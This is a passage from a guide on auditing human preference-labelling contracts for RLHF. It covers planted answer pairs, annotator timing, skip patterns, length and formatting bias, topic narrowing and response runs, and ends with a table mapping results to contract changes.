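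Treating one person's repeated judgements as independent can make weak evidence look strong. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues did this with 355 choices from 71 participants. Their main result, 69.6%, is still significantly more than half under the harshest correction, which counts each person only once. In another of their experiments, with 74 participants, 60% of choices favoured an answer without true and false statements marked. That result would no longer be significant under the same correction. The right correction probably lies between counting every choice and counting each person once.

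The buyer should spread planted pairs over the whole project and over each shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines records of crowd workers who each labelled 200 images. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images, then deteriorated sharply. Another declined in the second half and partly recovered, while passing eight of ten attention checks. The researchers picked these workers because their accuracy changed, so the two cases don't show how common such lapses are. But a test covering only the first half of the session would have missed both declines.

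### Signs in the ordinary labels

Other signs of drift cost less to look for if the vendor hands over its records. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, the datasets available for analysis usually lack workload records and don't reliably identify annotators. The contract should therefore require every label to come with an anonymous annotator code, the time spent and the pay terms. It should also require a list of the pairs each annotator skipped.

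**Time per item.** Published times vary too much to justify a fixed minimum. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), which covered helpfulness and harmlessness, reported a median of about 48 seconds per judgement. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), ranking two long answers to a difficult question took 419 seconds. Comparing annotators' times with those from their own first week is more informative, as is checking whether times fall faster under one contract than another.

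A fast annotator may be good at the job. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes an unusually fast annotator of short stories who turned out to be a professional reader with a steady pace. Leaving out this person's ratings changed the results by less than two percentage points. The buyer should act on falling times only if accuracy on planted pairs falls too.

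Annotators who avoid slow work will skip more hard pairs over time, but annotators may also skip pairs because they were instructed to. Butenko's annotators were told to skip anything that would take over 30 minutes or needed university-level knowledge of a field. Skips that cluster in one subject suggest the buyer needs a specialist. If annotators skip the slowest pairs in every subject, including ones they know well, the contract probably pays too little for the time those pairs take.

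**Length and format.** A buyer can estimate how much these features count in annotators' choices by fitting

log-odds of choosing A = b1·(extra length of A) + b2·(extra formatting in A) + b3·(truth)

where truth is 1 if only A is true, −1 if only B is true, and 0 otherwise. If b2 is 0.4 for an answer with a table, that answer beats an otherwise equal one 60% of the time. If b2 rises to 0.8 by the last week, it wins 69% of the time. A rise in b1 or b2 while b3 falls would be a sign of drift. The buyer needs the 500 expert-checked pairs for this, because in planted pairs the false answer is always the more polished one.

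Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, ran a similar analysis on 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated out of 100, accounting for repeated ratings by the same person. Among answers to the same prompt, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher, and the same increase in lists and headings with a rating 1.9 points higher. Some of this was a stated preference, since participants who asked for longer answers also gave length more weight in their ratings.

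Instructions can have the same effect. According to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Anthropic told the crowd workers behind the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF to consider how comprehensive an answer was, so workers who chose longer answers may have been following instructions. The kind of question matters too. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that structured formatting was relevant much more often in general chatbot comparisons than in conversations about values. A high weight on length is therefore weak evidence of drift by itself. The buyer should change the instructions or the reviewers' criteria if the weight grows over time on similar pairs, or is clearly larger under one contract.

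When annotators write their own prompts or choose from a queue, they may narrow their work to familiar topics. One measure of this is the effective number of topics, 1/Σp², where p is each topic's share of the items. Ten equally common topics give 10. If one topic takes half the items and the other nine share the rest equally, the result is 3.6.

But the annotators may not be responsible. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares two datasets whose annotators got the same instruction to start conversations about values. In one, 21 models wrote the answers independently, and the answers differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to respond. In the other, a single model was told to write answers with diverse values, and its answers differed more in topic. A buyer can check how the answers differ before paying for labels. If the topics narrow only where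 annotators choose their own items, the buyer should assign topics or set quotas.

**Runs of the same choice.** If the software randomly decides which answer appears first, a careful annotator's sequence of "first" and "second" should look like coin tosses, with runs of the same choice averaging two. Much longer runs suggest that the annotator is clicking without paying attention or that the software isn't randomising the order. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), two of three annotators gave longer runs of identical labels in later batches, where agreement also fell most steeply. The buyer should test the software first and shorten shifts if the order is properly randomised.

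Published audits cover several of these signs but contain little about pay. Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's predicted win rate on Chatbot Arena by 19 percentage points at equal length. But they had removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their analysis can't show whether voters chose better-formatted answers over more accurate ones. Lambert describes the link between companies' written specifications, their data and their models' behaviour as largely unaudited. No published audit seems to have combined planted pairs with randomly assigned pay.

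### Results that should change the contract

Before the first batch, the buyer should decide which results would change the contract. Testing five independent signs at the 5% level gives a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. The buyer should therefore base any change on the planted pairs and use the other signs mainly to decide where to look more closely.

| Result on planted pairs | Likely explanation | Change to the contract |
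|---|---|---|
| The bonus group is at least 7 points more accurate | Annotators could find the facts but needed a reason to | Give everyone the bonus |
| The flat group is at least 7 points more accurate | Expert reviewers are passing labels for something other than truth | Suspend the bonus and test the reviewers |
| Both groups are above 80%, with a gap under 7 points | The bonus adds little | Pay everyone a flat rate |
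| Both groups are below 60% | Annotators can't judge the pairs in the time they have | Allow more time or hire specialists |
| Accuracy falls while annotators pass more expert checks | Annotators have learned what reviewers look for | Change the reviewers, and hide annotators' choices from them |

The last result is the clearest sign of drift, because it means the work improves only where it affects pay. A low score on planted pairs in the first week doesn't show this, since the pairs are difficult by design.

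A gap under 7 points also doesn't prove the two contracts are equally good. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would take about 1,090 independent judgements per group, which would cost $54,500 for both groups at $25 per judgement. That is too much for a contract of this size, but only about a tenth of the $500,000 contract Lambert describes.
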